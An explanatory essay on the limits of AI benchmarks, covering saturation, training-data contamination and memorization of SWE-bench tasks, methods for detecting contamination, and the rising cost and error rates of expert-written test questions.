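A test can also be made harder, without harder questions, by requiring models to answer correctly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) has 544 easy prompts in families of four close variants. In one prompt, the model has to count the mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The Google team started each family with a question that at least one of five models from spring 2026 had gotten wrong in four tries.

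The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, so by ordinary standards the test was saturated at release. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers across repeated tries and across the variants in a family, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Some of this extra room comes from arithmetic alone. Suppose two models get 96% and 98% of single answers right and their mistakes are independent. Their chances of giving four correct answers in a row are 85% and 92%, so a 2-point gap becomes a 7-point gap. The uncertainty grows by about the same factor, so the stricter score is no better at showing which model is ahead. It provides new information only when models with similar single-try scores spread their mistakes differently. A model that always fails the same few questions is more predictable than one that occasionally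 fails any question.

The stricter score is still closer to what many users need. A company that automates a task thousands of times cares whether the model ever fails, and a single-try score of 97% can make a model seem more reliable than it is. But the benchmark may not stay useful for long. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so one large improvement in how models read images could remove most of the remaining room for progress. Google is already looking for more questions through a three-week contest, with $50,000 in prizes for people who find tasks that frontier models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

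### Will benchmarks survive?

On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham called the present a golden age of benchmarking because models can now do far more than older ones could, which gives benchmarks more abilities to test, even if they answer a smaller share of the questions people have. Burnham also pointed out that benchmarks had become saturated before. GPT-4 saturated many language tests, and the first reasoning models saturated several in mathematics, but GPQA lasted about a year after reasoning models arrived. If someone wants an AI system to do a task and it still fails after half a day of help, that task can become a benchmark.

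The podcast's host presented the pessimists' case that a good benchmark can now cost millions of dollars and last a year or two, and that if it takes six months to build, models may solve it before it comes out. Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski had seen this happen with MirrorCode, in which an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy, without seeing the code. He had expected it to be very hard, but models soon solved many of the early tasks. In one of these, the original program had about 16,000 lines, and Adamczewski guessed that an unaided engineer would need several weeks to rebuild it.

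Epoch's researchers replied that the benefits may grow along with the costs, because knowing what AI systems can do matters more as they become more powerful. Several people can write tasks at once, and AI tools speed up the programming, by a factor of two in Adamczewski's very tentative estimate. Authors could also publish a few sample tasks early and drop the project if models solve them, instead of working in private for months on a polished paper, as academics traditionally do. Burnham added that even a benchmark saturated on release is informative, because it shows that models can do the tasks.

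This is a strong case that people will keep building benchmarks, but it gives less support to the leverage argument. The public can learn something from a test that models pass on the day of its release, but developers have nothing to work toward. Epoch also says that the remedies it favors, such as longer tasks and human graders, take more money and time. Burnham doubts that developers with budgets in the tens of billions are "hanging off every word" of benchmarks from small outside groups, because they surely have well-funded tests of their own.

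## Contamination: when models have seen the test

A benchmark can also lose its value before models reach the maximum score, if they have seen its questions or answers during training. A high score may then reflect memory instead of ability. University groups have particular reason to worry, because the free public material that lets them build a benchmark cheaply is also what developers train on.

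### What a model may have seen

The most direct kind of contamination is verbatim exposure, in which the training data contain the test items themselves. This can happen by accident. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data, which its developers publish. They found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reported scores. The team has since fixed the error.

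Training data can also include the source material behind a test. If it includes a software project's later code or release notes, the model may have learned how the programmers fixed a bug that became a SWE-bench task, even if SWE-bench itself was not in the data. Removing the benchmark's own files from the training data doesn't prevent this.

Finally, the training data may contain paraphrases of test problems. One item in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, asks for a function that turns a list of lists into a single flat list. Olmo 3's training data included a different program that does the same job. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of the model's fine-tuning data and 1% of its pretraining data for such matches, and found at least one for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of a set of contest problems from the website Codeforces. Developers usually filter their data by looking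 for shared wording, and no single filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the matches.

The team then measured how much paraphrases raise scores. They chose MuSR, a reasoning test with no paraphrases in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. They paraphrased half of its 250 items and mixed four new versions of each into 10,000 ordinary training examples, matching the rate they had estimated for MBPP. Three small models trained on this mixture outscored copies trained without the paraphrases by 10 to 11 points on the other half of the items, which had not been paraphrased. Dropping the affected items from a benchmark therefore doesn't fully correct the score.

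Contamination of this kind is hard to separate from ordinary learning. In another experiment, training on paraphrases of MBPP items raised Olmo 3's score on HumanEval, a separate programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%. The model may simply have become better at writing short programs.

### Why cheap tests are the most exposed

Benchmark builders can collect published questions for free, usually with the answers, but a developer's web crawler can collect them just as easily. This is true of MMLU's exam questions and even more so of SWE-bench, which uses the Python projects that programmers discuss most online and that are most useful for training coding models. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench and up to 53% of the time for files outside it.

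Tests with images have the same problem. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that most of the question-and-answer pairs in CharXiv, a test based on charts from research papers, appeared in the model's training data. It also found a large share of MMMU-Pro's images there, mainly from textbooks and homework-help sites. Anthropic couldn't tell how much this had helped the model, so it left MMMU-Pro out of the card.

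### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI published the audit that led it to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The audit covered 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked any flaw they reported. They found material flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%), which OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark because of how OpenAI chose the tasks, but the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16.4% of it.

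In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details that the description left out. One task came from pylint, a program that checks Python code. A user had complained that its diagrams ignored type hints, which are notes about what kind of data a program expects. The tests called a function named "get_annotation," which the original programmer had invented and the user never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name failed. In 26 more tasks, the tests checked for work beyond what the description asked for. The description of a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, covered one bug, but the original programmer had fixed three at once and the tests covered them all. The other seven tasks had various flaws.

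OpenAI also tested whether models remembered the benchmark. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, tests and human-written fix, then gave it 15 turns to draw information out of another model, either a version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Google's Gemini 3 Flash. One judge model rated how much each answer revealed about the task, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself.

All three models reproduced details of some tasks or fixes. GPT-5.2 was given a phrase about a Django bug that occurred when a username was missing. It answered with the exact condition that Django's programmers had added, including a check for a missing password that was not in the phrase. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment verbatim and named its file. Gemini 3 Flash recited parts of a task's description and fix when given only the task's identifier.

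These examples show that the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI didn't say how many tasks they remembered. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate this for a different group of models. They revealed each task's description piece by piece, and experts judged whether a model's answers contained facts it hadn't been shown. Every model showed signs of memory on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled specific parts of the fix or the tests. The lower figure is more convincing because the higher one includes cases in which a model only named the right file or function, which a model that knows Django well could sometimes guess.

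Memorization and faulty tasks cause more trouble together than separately. If a test requires a name that the description doesn't mention, a model that solves the problem by reasoning will probably fail, while one that remembers the original fix can pass. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a new Django setting called "edit_only," which the description didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django might have added such a setting around version 4.1, which was correct. The model could have learned this from Django's release notes without having seen the benchmark.

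Faulty tasks also matter more as scores rise. When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, the best model still failed about 96 tasks, and the 82 tasks flagged as faulty could have accounted for most of those failures. The last few points developers were competing for may therefore have depended largely on what their models remembered.

### What a score of 95% implies

A model that solved all 418 unflagged tasks and none of the flagged ones would score 83.6%. In June 2026 Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Fable 5, averaged over five trials. That leaves 25 failures per trial. Even if every one of them was on a flagged task, the model passed the other 57. In general, a model with score *s* on *n* tasks, of which *k* are flagged, must have passed at least

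*k* − *n*(1 − *s*)

of the flagged ones. The real number for Fable 5 is probably higher than 57, since some of its failures were presumably on sound tasks.

Fable 5 may have remembered what the descriptions left out, as GPT-5.2 apparently did with "edit_only." It may also have guessed well from the surrounding code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, notes that nearby code and a project's conventions can often resolve an ambiguity. The pylint tests that called "get_annotation" also called "get_visibility," so a programmer who followed that pattern might have guessed the right name with some luck.

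Some of the flawed tasks may still have been solvable. OpenAI selected tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, so it may have solved some of them occasionally. A thorough model could also pass the SymPy task by noticing the other two bugs while working on the first. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks, or 25 to 50, have errors. If only 25 tasks are impossible, a model can score 95% without passing any of them, but if 50 are impossible, a model with that score must have passed at least 25 of them.

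The kind of flaw also matters, as SWE-bench Pro shows. Engineers hired for the July audit judged 249 of its 731 public tasks to be broken. Claude Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, failing 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 105 of the broken ones. But for about 69 of the broken tasks, the engineers' main complaint was that the tests were too lenient, and a model can pass a lenient test without remembering anything. Excluding those tasks lowers the minimum to 36. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post about an independent audit, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. At 15%, the minimum is zero.

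OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February partly because its models had memorized less of it, and none had reproduced a complete fix word for word. In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation because of broken tasks in the benchmark.

### Anthropic's checks for memorization

Anthropic had looked for memorization in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. A Claude model compared each proposed fix with the human one and estimated the probability that the fix was memorized. Signs of memorization included identical code where other solutions were possible, but Anthropic told the Claude model to ignore similarities that any competent solution would share. Anthropic then removed every task on which any compared model's fix looked suspicious and recalculated the scores. It repeated this with stricter and looser definitions of "suspicious."

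At a fairly strict setting, this filtering removed 8% to 15% of the tasks from each of three versions of SWE-bench. Mythos Preview's lead over the older Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. On SWE-bench Verified the lead had been 13.1 points, so most of it remained. Anthropic concluded that memorization did not explain the improvement, although it found some cases of memorization. In one, the model worked out and tested its own solution, then reproduced the exact helper functions from the human fix.

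This is good evidence that Mythos Preview was better at programming than Opus 4.6, but it doesn't show how later models passed so many flagged tasks. A model that has memorized only a required name can write everything else itself, and the result won't look copied. Mythos Preview also did about as well when Anthropic put the suspicious tasks back, while the older models did worse. Anthropic acknowledges that this is consistent with the new model having memorized some of the harder tasks. The June card for Fable 5 refers to this analysis and doesn't report a new one. Engineers could learn more by tracing how a model arrived at each missing detail in the 82 tasks that OpenAI flagged.

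*BenchChecker* (2026) suggests that memory helps most on hard tasks. Removing contaminated tasks lowered the scores of the ten best entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard by up to 11.8% in relative terms, which would turn a score of 75% into about 66%. On tasks that would take a person one to four hours, all ten scores fell by more than 20%. But only about 45 of the 500 tasks take an hour or more, so removing a few of them can change that result a lot. Also, most of these entries used Claude 4 models, which were much weaker than Fable 5.

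### Ways to detect contamination

Authors can add a canary string, a long random code, to every file of a benchmark. Developers can then search their training data for the code and delete any file that contains it. If a finished model can reproduce the code, it almost certainly trained on one of those files. A canary string is easy to add, but it protects a benchmark only if developers filter for it. People who copy a question into a blog post will probably leave the code out, and the code can't protect source material that was already online.

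An order test uses the probabilities a model assigns to text to detect verbatim exposure to a benchmark. A model that has never seen the benchmark's file should not systematically assign a higher probability to the published order of the questions than to a random order. Suppose a tester compares the published order with 99 random shuffles, and the model gives the published order the highest probability. If the original order was arbitrary, this would happen by chance only once in 100 times. The test takes little compute, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which developers of closed models usually don't provide. It also can't detect exposure to paraphrases or source material.

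*Cross-Context Verification* proposes a way to detect contamination in closed models. The tester gives a model the same task in several separate sessions, on the theory that a model relying on memory will repeat itself, while one that reasons will vary its answers. This requires several runs per task, and it can mislead when a bug has one obvious fix, which a model could reach every time by reasoning.

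Testers can also check for contamination by taking away something the model should need to answer the questions. BrowseComp's questions are supposed to require a web search, but Mythos Preview answered 24.0% of them correctly with no search tools and its extended reasoning turned off. In some of its longer answers, it still deduced the solution. When Anthropic considered only the short answers, 15.1% were correct, which it thinks is a better upper limit on memorization.

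A more thorough method is to rewrite the test so that it requires the same skill but looks different. Chen and colleagues did this for SWE-bench Verified. They reworded each issue, renamed the project's files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote some of it without changing its behavior. For instance, Django's "QuerySet" could become "LedgerSuite." They kept the original bug and used the original tests to check whether a model had fixed it.

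| Model | Original tasks solved | Rewritten tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

The Gemini model's scores cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorization, so its larger drop is expected. For the other three models, renaming lowered scores the most, while rewording the issue had little or no effect.

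Rewriting might have made the tasks harder for all models, including those with no memory of them. To check this, Chen and colleagues tried 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the changes. This suggests that rewriting didn't make the tasks harder, but it is not conclusive. If the model had lost the same fraction of its score as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved 14 or 15, and chance could easily hide a difference that small.

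Even a genuine drop in performance doesn't prove that a model remembered the answers. Programmers who know Django would also slow down if somebody renamed all of its parts, though their knowledge is a real skill. In one example, the agent reached the same fix in both versions but needed 217 actions on the rewritten one instead of 37. Testing with rewritten tasks also takes more computing and human work, because the models read 2.4 to 3.6 times as much text and people had to check samples of every kind of change.

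A rewritten version of a benchmark can also help show that contamination did not inflate scores much. Anthropic rewrote 100 CharXiv items by hand, for example asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview and two competing models scored higher on the new items than on the originals. Most of CharXiv's questions and answers were in Mythos Preview's training data, yet they seem to have helped it very little. Finding test items in the training data is therefore not enough to show that a score is too high. Anthropic couldn't do the same for MMMU-Pro because too few of its questions had an obvious variant of equal difficulty.

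### Fresh questions

LiveCodeBench takes its problems from programming contests and records the date of each one. A tester can score a model only on problems published after its training data ends, which the model can't have seen. Because contest organizers keep writing new problems, a university group has the resources to keep such a benchmark up to date.

Only a few problems are new enough to test the latest model fairly. A comparison of several models has to use problems newer than all of them, so the usable set shrinks with every release. ArXivMath, which takes its questions from each month's mathematics papers, had 49 problems in its June 2026 set, too few for small gaps between models to mean much.

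Even recent questions may be contaminated. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, released in September, on the June set. The model scored 91.3% without tools, but Anthropic warned that its training data might include some of the papers and said it had not checked. Recent dates also don't protect against paraphrases. The solution to a new contest problem can rely on a method the model has practiced on many older problems, as the Codeforces matches in Olmo 3's data suggest.

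Models with tools can also find answers during the test. A copy of a software project normally includes its whole history, so an agent working on an old bug could look up the later fix. To prevent this, Epoch AI deletes the history after the issue's date and cuts off network access. On Humanity's Last Exam, where models may search the web, Anthropic blocks sites known to discuss the questions. It also has another model read the transcripts, and marks an answer wrong if it came from such a site. These precautions take fairly little effort, but they don't remove answers a model learned in training.

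### Secret questions

The strongest defense is a held-out test set, whose questions the authors keep secret. ImageNet's organizers could do this easily because entrants ran their own systems and only the correct labels had to stay hidden. With a closed model, the tester keeps the answers but has to send the questions to the developer's servers and trust the developer not to keep or study them. This was the reason for ARC Prize's dispute with Anthropic over data retention.

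A secret test also needs a keeper everyone trusts. Outsiders can't run the test, so the keeper must be able to pay to run it on new models. The keeper also must not share the questions with one developer, a concern that OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath raised. RiemannBench, a private set of 25 research-level mathematics problems, belongs to Surge AI, which sells training data to the companies it tests. That doesn't mean Surge has misused the problems, but outsiders can't verify that it hasn't. A university would have less of a conflict of interest but might struggle to pay for the runs.

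Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders could audit SWE-bench Pro's public tasks because they could read the descriptions, run the tests and see where the two didn't match. If the tasks had been secret, developers might have spent months trying to raise their scores on a benchmark with hundreds of broken tasks.

Authors can reduce this problem by publishing some items and hiding others of the same kind. Outsiders can then check the quality of the public items, and a much higher score on them than on the hidden ones would suggest contamination. The Legal Agent Benchmark has both a public set and one held out by Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 9.6% on the public tasks and 10.4% on the hidden ones, so there was no sign that exposure had helped. The comparison works only if both sets are equally hard, and authors have to write enough tasks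 for two tests.

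## The rising cost of expert-written questions and of checking them

Fresh and secret benchmarks both need new questions, and suitable ones have become harder to find. MMLU drew on the expertise of exam writers, but a question that current models fail usually needs one expert to write it and others to confirm the answer.

### Why harder questions cost more

Benchmark builders who keep only the questions that leading models get wrong have to discard more questions as models improve. Faulty questions also make up a growing share of those that remain, because when the listed answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong and the question is kept.

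Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answers in the key. If the model never happens to give the same wrong answer as the key, all 50 pass the filter. If the model can solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, only 190 of those pass, so 21% of the surviving questions are faulty. In general, the faulty share after filtering is

*f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)),

where *f* is the faulty share of submissions and *p* is the share of sound questions the model can solve. The table keeps *f* at 5%.

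| Sound questions the model solves | Sound questions left | Faulty questions left | Faulty share | Submissions per sound question left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% | 2 |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% | 5 |
| 95% | about 48 | 50 | 51% | 21 |
| 99% | about 10 | 50 | 84% | 105 |

Experienced writers learn which kinds of questions models get wrong, so their success rate may not fall this fast. But checking gets harder too. When a strong model's answer differs from the answer key, the checker has to know the subject well enough to tell which is right, and fewer people can do that each year.

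### How four benchmarks got their questions

GPQA's builders at New York University checked the questions by having other people attempt them. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Other experts who had or were pursuing doctorates in the same fields answered 65% correctly, or 74% excluding clear mistakes recognized in retrospect. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, although they spent over half an hour per question on average and could search the web. If three of them attempted every question, their attempts took more than 670 hours in total.

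GPQA Diamond, the subset that developers usually report, keeps the 198 questions that both experts got right and most outsiders got wrong. Requiring both experts to be right removes most faulty questions, because if the answer key is wrong and the experts are guessing among four options, both will match it only about 6% of the time. Faulty questions can still get through when both experts share the writer's misconception. The rule also discards nearly half of the sound questions if each expert solves 74% of them, since both will then solve only about 55%. The builders therefore have to pay for about two questions to get one.

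*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* describes a $500,000 prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam, which paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Everyone with an accepted question could also become a coauthor. Nearly 1,000 experts from 50 countries contributed. The pool averages $200 for each of the 2,500 questions in the public set, not counting staff time. But at most 550 questions won money, so for at least 1,950 of them the only reward was the offer of coauthorship.

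Contributors made over 70,000 attempts to write a question that leading models would fail, and about 13,000 succeeded. Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each of these questions one to three reviews, and the organizers and expert reviewers chose the final set from about 6,000 candidates. If the average question got two 15-minute reviews at $60 an hour, the first round of checking would cost $390,000 ($156 per published question), an amount equal to most of the prize money.

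Unlike GPQA's experts, the reviewers did not have to solve the questions. Under their instructions, they could also skip verifying a writer's full explanation if that would take more than five minutes. This made it possible to review 13,000 questions, but it was a weak check on the faulty ones that pass the model filter. If the writers' answers were wrong for just 5% of the 70,000 attempted questions, and all of those questions passed the filter, they would make up 27% of the 13,000.

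Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. More than 70 mathematicians helped create the benchmark, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025). They reportedly received about $300 to $1,000 per problem, or $90,000 to $300,000 for the first 300. A checker who solves a problem from scratch may need as much time as the writer did, so a thorough check can double the labor.

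OpenAI built GDPval from professional work instead of exam questions. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The task writers needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Each task then went through an average of five human reviews, about 6,600 in all.

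Each of these tasks takes an expert seven hours on average. At $60 an hour, that would be $420 a task and about $550,000 for the full set, but OpenAI may not have paid for all of those hours, because the tasks are based on work the experts had done in their jobs. Grading adds a cost that the three question sets don't have. Experts compare a model's work with a human's without being told which is which, and each comparison takes over an hour. OpenAI collected nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks for each model, which comes to 1,980 comparisons and at least $119,000 per model at the same hourly rate. Patwardhan and colleagues list cost among the benchmark's limitations.

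| Benchmark | Size | Writers' reward | Main check before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 448 questions | Payment | Experts and outsiders attempted every question |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 public questions | Prizes for up to 550 questions, coauthorship for the rest | Models had to fail, then one to three reviews and a final selection |
| FrontierMath | 350 problems at first | Reportedly $300 to $1,000 per problem | Expert mathematicians vetted the problems |
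| GDPval | 1,320 tasks | Payment, amount undisclosed | About five expert reviews per task |

These benchmarks cover different subjects, so comparing them doesn't show how the cost of the same kind of question has changed. But they all needed far more expert labor per question than MMLU did. Only GPQA came from a university-led group.

### The benchmark ceiling model

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that this cost will keep rising and uses a formal model to explain why. The paper was published through micro1, a company that recruits experts to train and evaluate AI systems. Esposito is its chief economist, and the company would benefit if AI developers came to see such experts as scarce.

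The model treats a benchmark score as an imperfect signal of quality:

*s<sub>i</sub>* = *q<sub>i</sub>* + *ξ<sub>i</sub>* + *ε<sub>i</sub>*/*B<sub>t</sub>*

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the score of AI system *i*, and *q<sub>i</sub>* is its true quality, which nobody can observe directly. *ξ<sub>i</sub>* is systematic bias, for example from contamination, and *ε<sub>i</sub>* is random noise. *B<sub>t</sub>* is the benchmark's validity at time *t*. When validity falls by half, the noise in the scores doubles.

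Validity is the sum of what the individual items contribute:

*B<sub>t</sub>* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *ω<sub>j</sub>* *φ*(*θ<sub>j</sub>* − *c<sub>t</sub>*)(1 − *z<sub>j</sub>*)

Each item *j* has a weight *ω<sub>j</sub>*, a difficulty *θ<sub>j</sub>* and an exposure *z<sub>j</sub>* between 0 and 1, which measures how far developers or models already know what to expect from it. The best models have capability *c<sub>t</sub>*. The function *φ* is highest when an item's difficulty equals that capability and falls as the item gets easier or harder, because items that every model solves or every model fails can't distinguish between models.

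For example, suppose *φ*(*x*) = *e*<sup>−*x*²</sup> and a test has 100 unexposed items at each of difficulties 0, 1 and 2, all with weight 1. When the best models have a capability of 2, validity is about 139, and the hardest 100 items account for 72% of it. When capability reaches 3, validity falls to 39, the hardest items account for 95% of it, and the noise is 3.6 times as large as it was at a capability of 2. At a capability of 4, validity is below 2 and the test is nearly useless.

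This is what Esposito and Zhang mean by signal concentrating in the hardest items. More precisely, it concentrates in the items closest to the limit of what the best models can do. Those are the hardest items in an aging test, but not in a new test that every model fails.

To restore validity, a builder has to add items with a difficulty near *c<sub>t</sub>*. In the model, the cost of an item, *C*(*θ*), is convex, so each step up in difficulty adds more to the cost than the step before. If items of difficulty 1, 2 and 3 cost $200, $400 and $800, the first step adds $200 and the second adds $400. Replacement items must get harder as AI systems improve, so their cost rises along the same curve. Esposito and Zhang assume a convex cost because there are few people who know a field deeply, can judge cases that no rule covers and understand how AI systems fail. They think 10,000 less expert writers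 could not replace 100 of these people, because most of the writers' items would be too easy.

The last part of the model explains why private builders spend too little. Everyone who relies on a benchmark benefits from its validity, including regulators, customers and rival developers, but the builder receives only a fraction *α* of that value. Society would gain most if spending continued until an extra dollar produced only a dollar of value in total, but a private builder stops sooner, when an extra dollar brings the builder only a dollar of value.

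A builder who receives only part of a benchmark's value can spend much less on it than would be best for society. Suppose that spending *I* thousand dollars on a benchmark creates value worth 20√*I* thousand dollars. The net value to society, 20√*I* − *I*, is highest when spending is $100,000. A builder who pays the full cost but receives half of the value will maximize 10√*I* − *I*, and so spend only $25,000.

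### How well the assumptions hold up

Esposito and Zhang support the scarcity claim with pay data on more than 1,000 professionals who did tasks through micro1. The professionals earned on average 15% to 25% more per hour for these tasks than in their main jobs. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest.

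This is decent evidence that hard evaluation work pays better, but comparing the hardest and easiest tasks can't show whether the cost curve is convex. The data also compare different tasks, so they don't show how prices change as models improve. The 28-point difference is also small, amounting to $28 an hour for someone whose main job pays $100. In the filtering example, by contrast, writers needed four times as many submissions per sound question when the model's success rate rose from 80% to 95%. If costs do rise steeply, most of the increase probably comes from the extra hours needed to produce a usable question, which hourly pay doesn't measure.

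The model also assumes that harder items require better experts. This fits exam questions, but AI models and people don't always find the same things hard. Humanity's First Exam consists of prompts that are easy for people, and MirrorCode is hard mainly because its tasks are long. Builders of such tests can look for weaknesses that they can test without rare knowledge, though the best models' scores on both suggest that those weaknesses may not last long.

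The assumption about private returns fits companies better than university groups. The contributors to Humanity's Last Exam who won no prize worked for authorship, and a doctoral student may put a year into a benchmark for a thesis. These rewards don't depend on how much money the benchmark makes. But they encourage people to publish new tests more than to repair old ones, so academics may still spend too little on keeping a test valid.

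If AI could write the questions, harder questions would not have to cost more. This works best when the builder starts from a known answer, for example by breaking a working program and asking models to repair it. But a model that can't reliably answer a question in law or biology can't supply a reliable answer key for it either, so a human expert still has to verify the answer, which is the expensive part of the work.

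Epoch AI suggests relying on judgments that people already make. When companies entered AI systems in the International Mathematical Olympiad, they could use a grading practice that mathematicians had developed over decades. Builders could also test whether an AI system can win a best paper award at a conference, publish a law review article or win a short-story contest. Builders pay little for the experts' time because somebody else has already organized the judging. But the results arrive on the journal's or contest's schedule, and editors may not welcome many AI submissions.

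Other substitutes for question sets are expensive too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* discusses uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with AI help than without it. One such study in biology took months, long enough for developers to release a stronger model. Surveys of researchers are faster, but they collect opinions about what models can do instead of testing the models.

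### Finding the errors afterward

Checking continues after a benchmark comes out, often by people who didn't build it. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), FutureHouse used its own agent and outside experts to check 321 answers. Published research directly contradicted about 29% of them and supported about half. For the other 20% or so, the right answer depended on how one interpreted the question.

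One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The listed answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of it, that it would probably be a solid, and that published tables of Earth's noble gases leave it out. A question like this passes a model filter easily, because a well-informed model will name a gas that occurs in nature and be marked wrong.

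FutureHouse blamed the light review and the incentive to write questions that models fail. Phan and colleagues, who built the benchmark, responded with their own check and reported in a revised preprint that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. The figure would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from how many experts have to object, so a builder who wants a firm answer has to pay for several opinions on each question.

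Even the higher estimate applies to only part of the test. If 29% of the 321 answers are wrong, that is about 93 questions, or 3.7% of the full 2,500. The review did not cover mathematics, which makes up 41% of the benchmark.

Developers kept using the test after the criticism. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the mentions of Humanity's Last Exam in 2025 announcements came after FutureHouse published its review. The review appeared almost exactly six months after the benchmark, so at a steady rate slightly under half of the mentions would have come after it. Developers reported the test more often after learning about the errors, perhaps because their models had begun to get respectable scores. A builder who does little checking may lose little influence, at least while scores are low enough that the errors don't decide which developer is ahead.

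FrontierMath had even more errors, although experts wrote its problems. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then checked the set. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), Epoch revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, so 42% had errors. If the answer key was wrong for all of those problems, a perfect mathematician could have scored only 58% on the original version.

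Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models broadly similar. This makes sense if the errors had lowered all strong models' scores by about the same number of points. Such errors do little harm to a competition between developers, but they mislead anyone who uses the score to measure how much mathematics AI can do.

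### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI combined AI and human checkers in its July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 as suspicious. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In one, AI agents explored each project's code, ran its tests and looked at why models had failed, repeating this several times per task before a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task, forming their own opinions before looking at the AI's analysis.

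The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. The engineers' most common verdict was never "not broken" for a flagged task. When the agents identified a particular kind of fault, the engineers' labels overlapped with theirs 74% of the time. The biggest difference was over tests that let incomplete solutions pass, which the engineers reported more than twice as often.

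The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one faulty task from the OpenLibrary project. The instructions specified a single space in the output, but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

Five reviews of each flagged task come to 1,430 reviews. Reviewing every task that way would have taken 3,655, so the filter saved about 61% of the human work. But the engineers never saw the 445 tasks that the filter passed, and any broken ones among them would push the true share of broken tasks above 34%. AI evidently makes checking take much less expert work, but it doesn't replace the experts. The result is also evidence against the simplest version of the ceiling argument, that rising capability only makes evaluation harder. OpenAI notes that more capable models can find faults that were previously too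 costly to look for.

When models help check a benchmark, its builders may change the answer key to match the leading models' answers. A mistake that those models share would then become part of the test. Experts can partly guard against this by working out their own answers before they see the AI's analysis, as OpenAI's engineers did.

When OpenAI withdrew its endorsement, it didn't name a replacement. It asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models, because issues and tests from real projects were written for people who could discuss them with each other. This puts university groups at a disadvantage, since they would have to pay experts for the kind of material SWE-bench collected for free.

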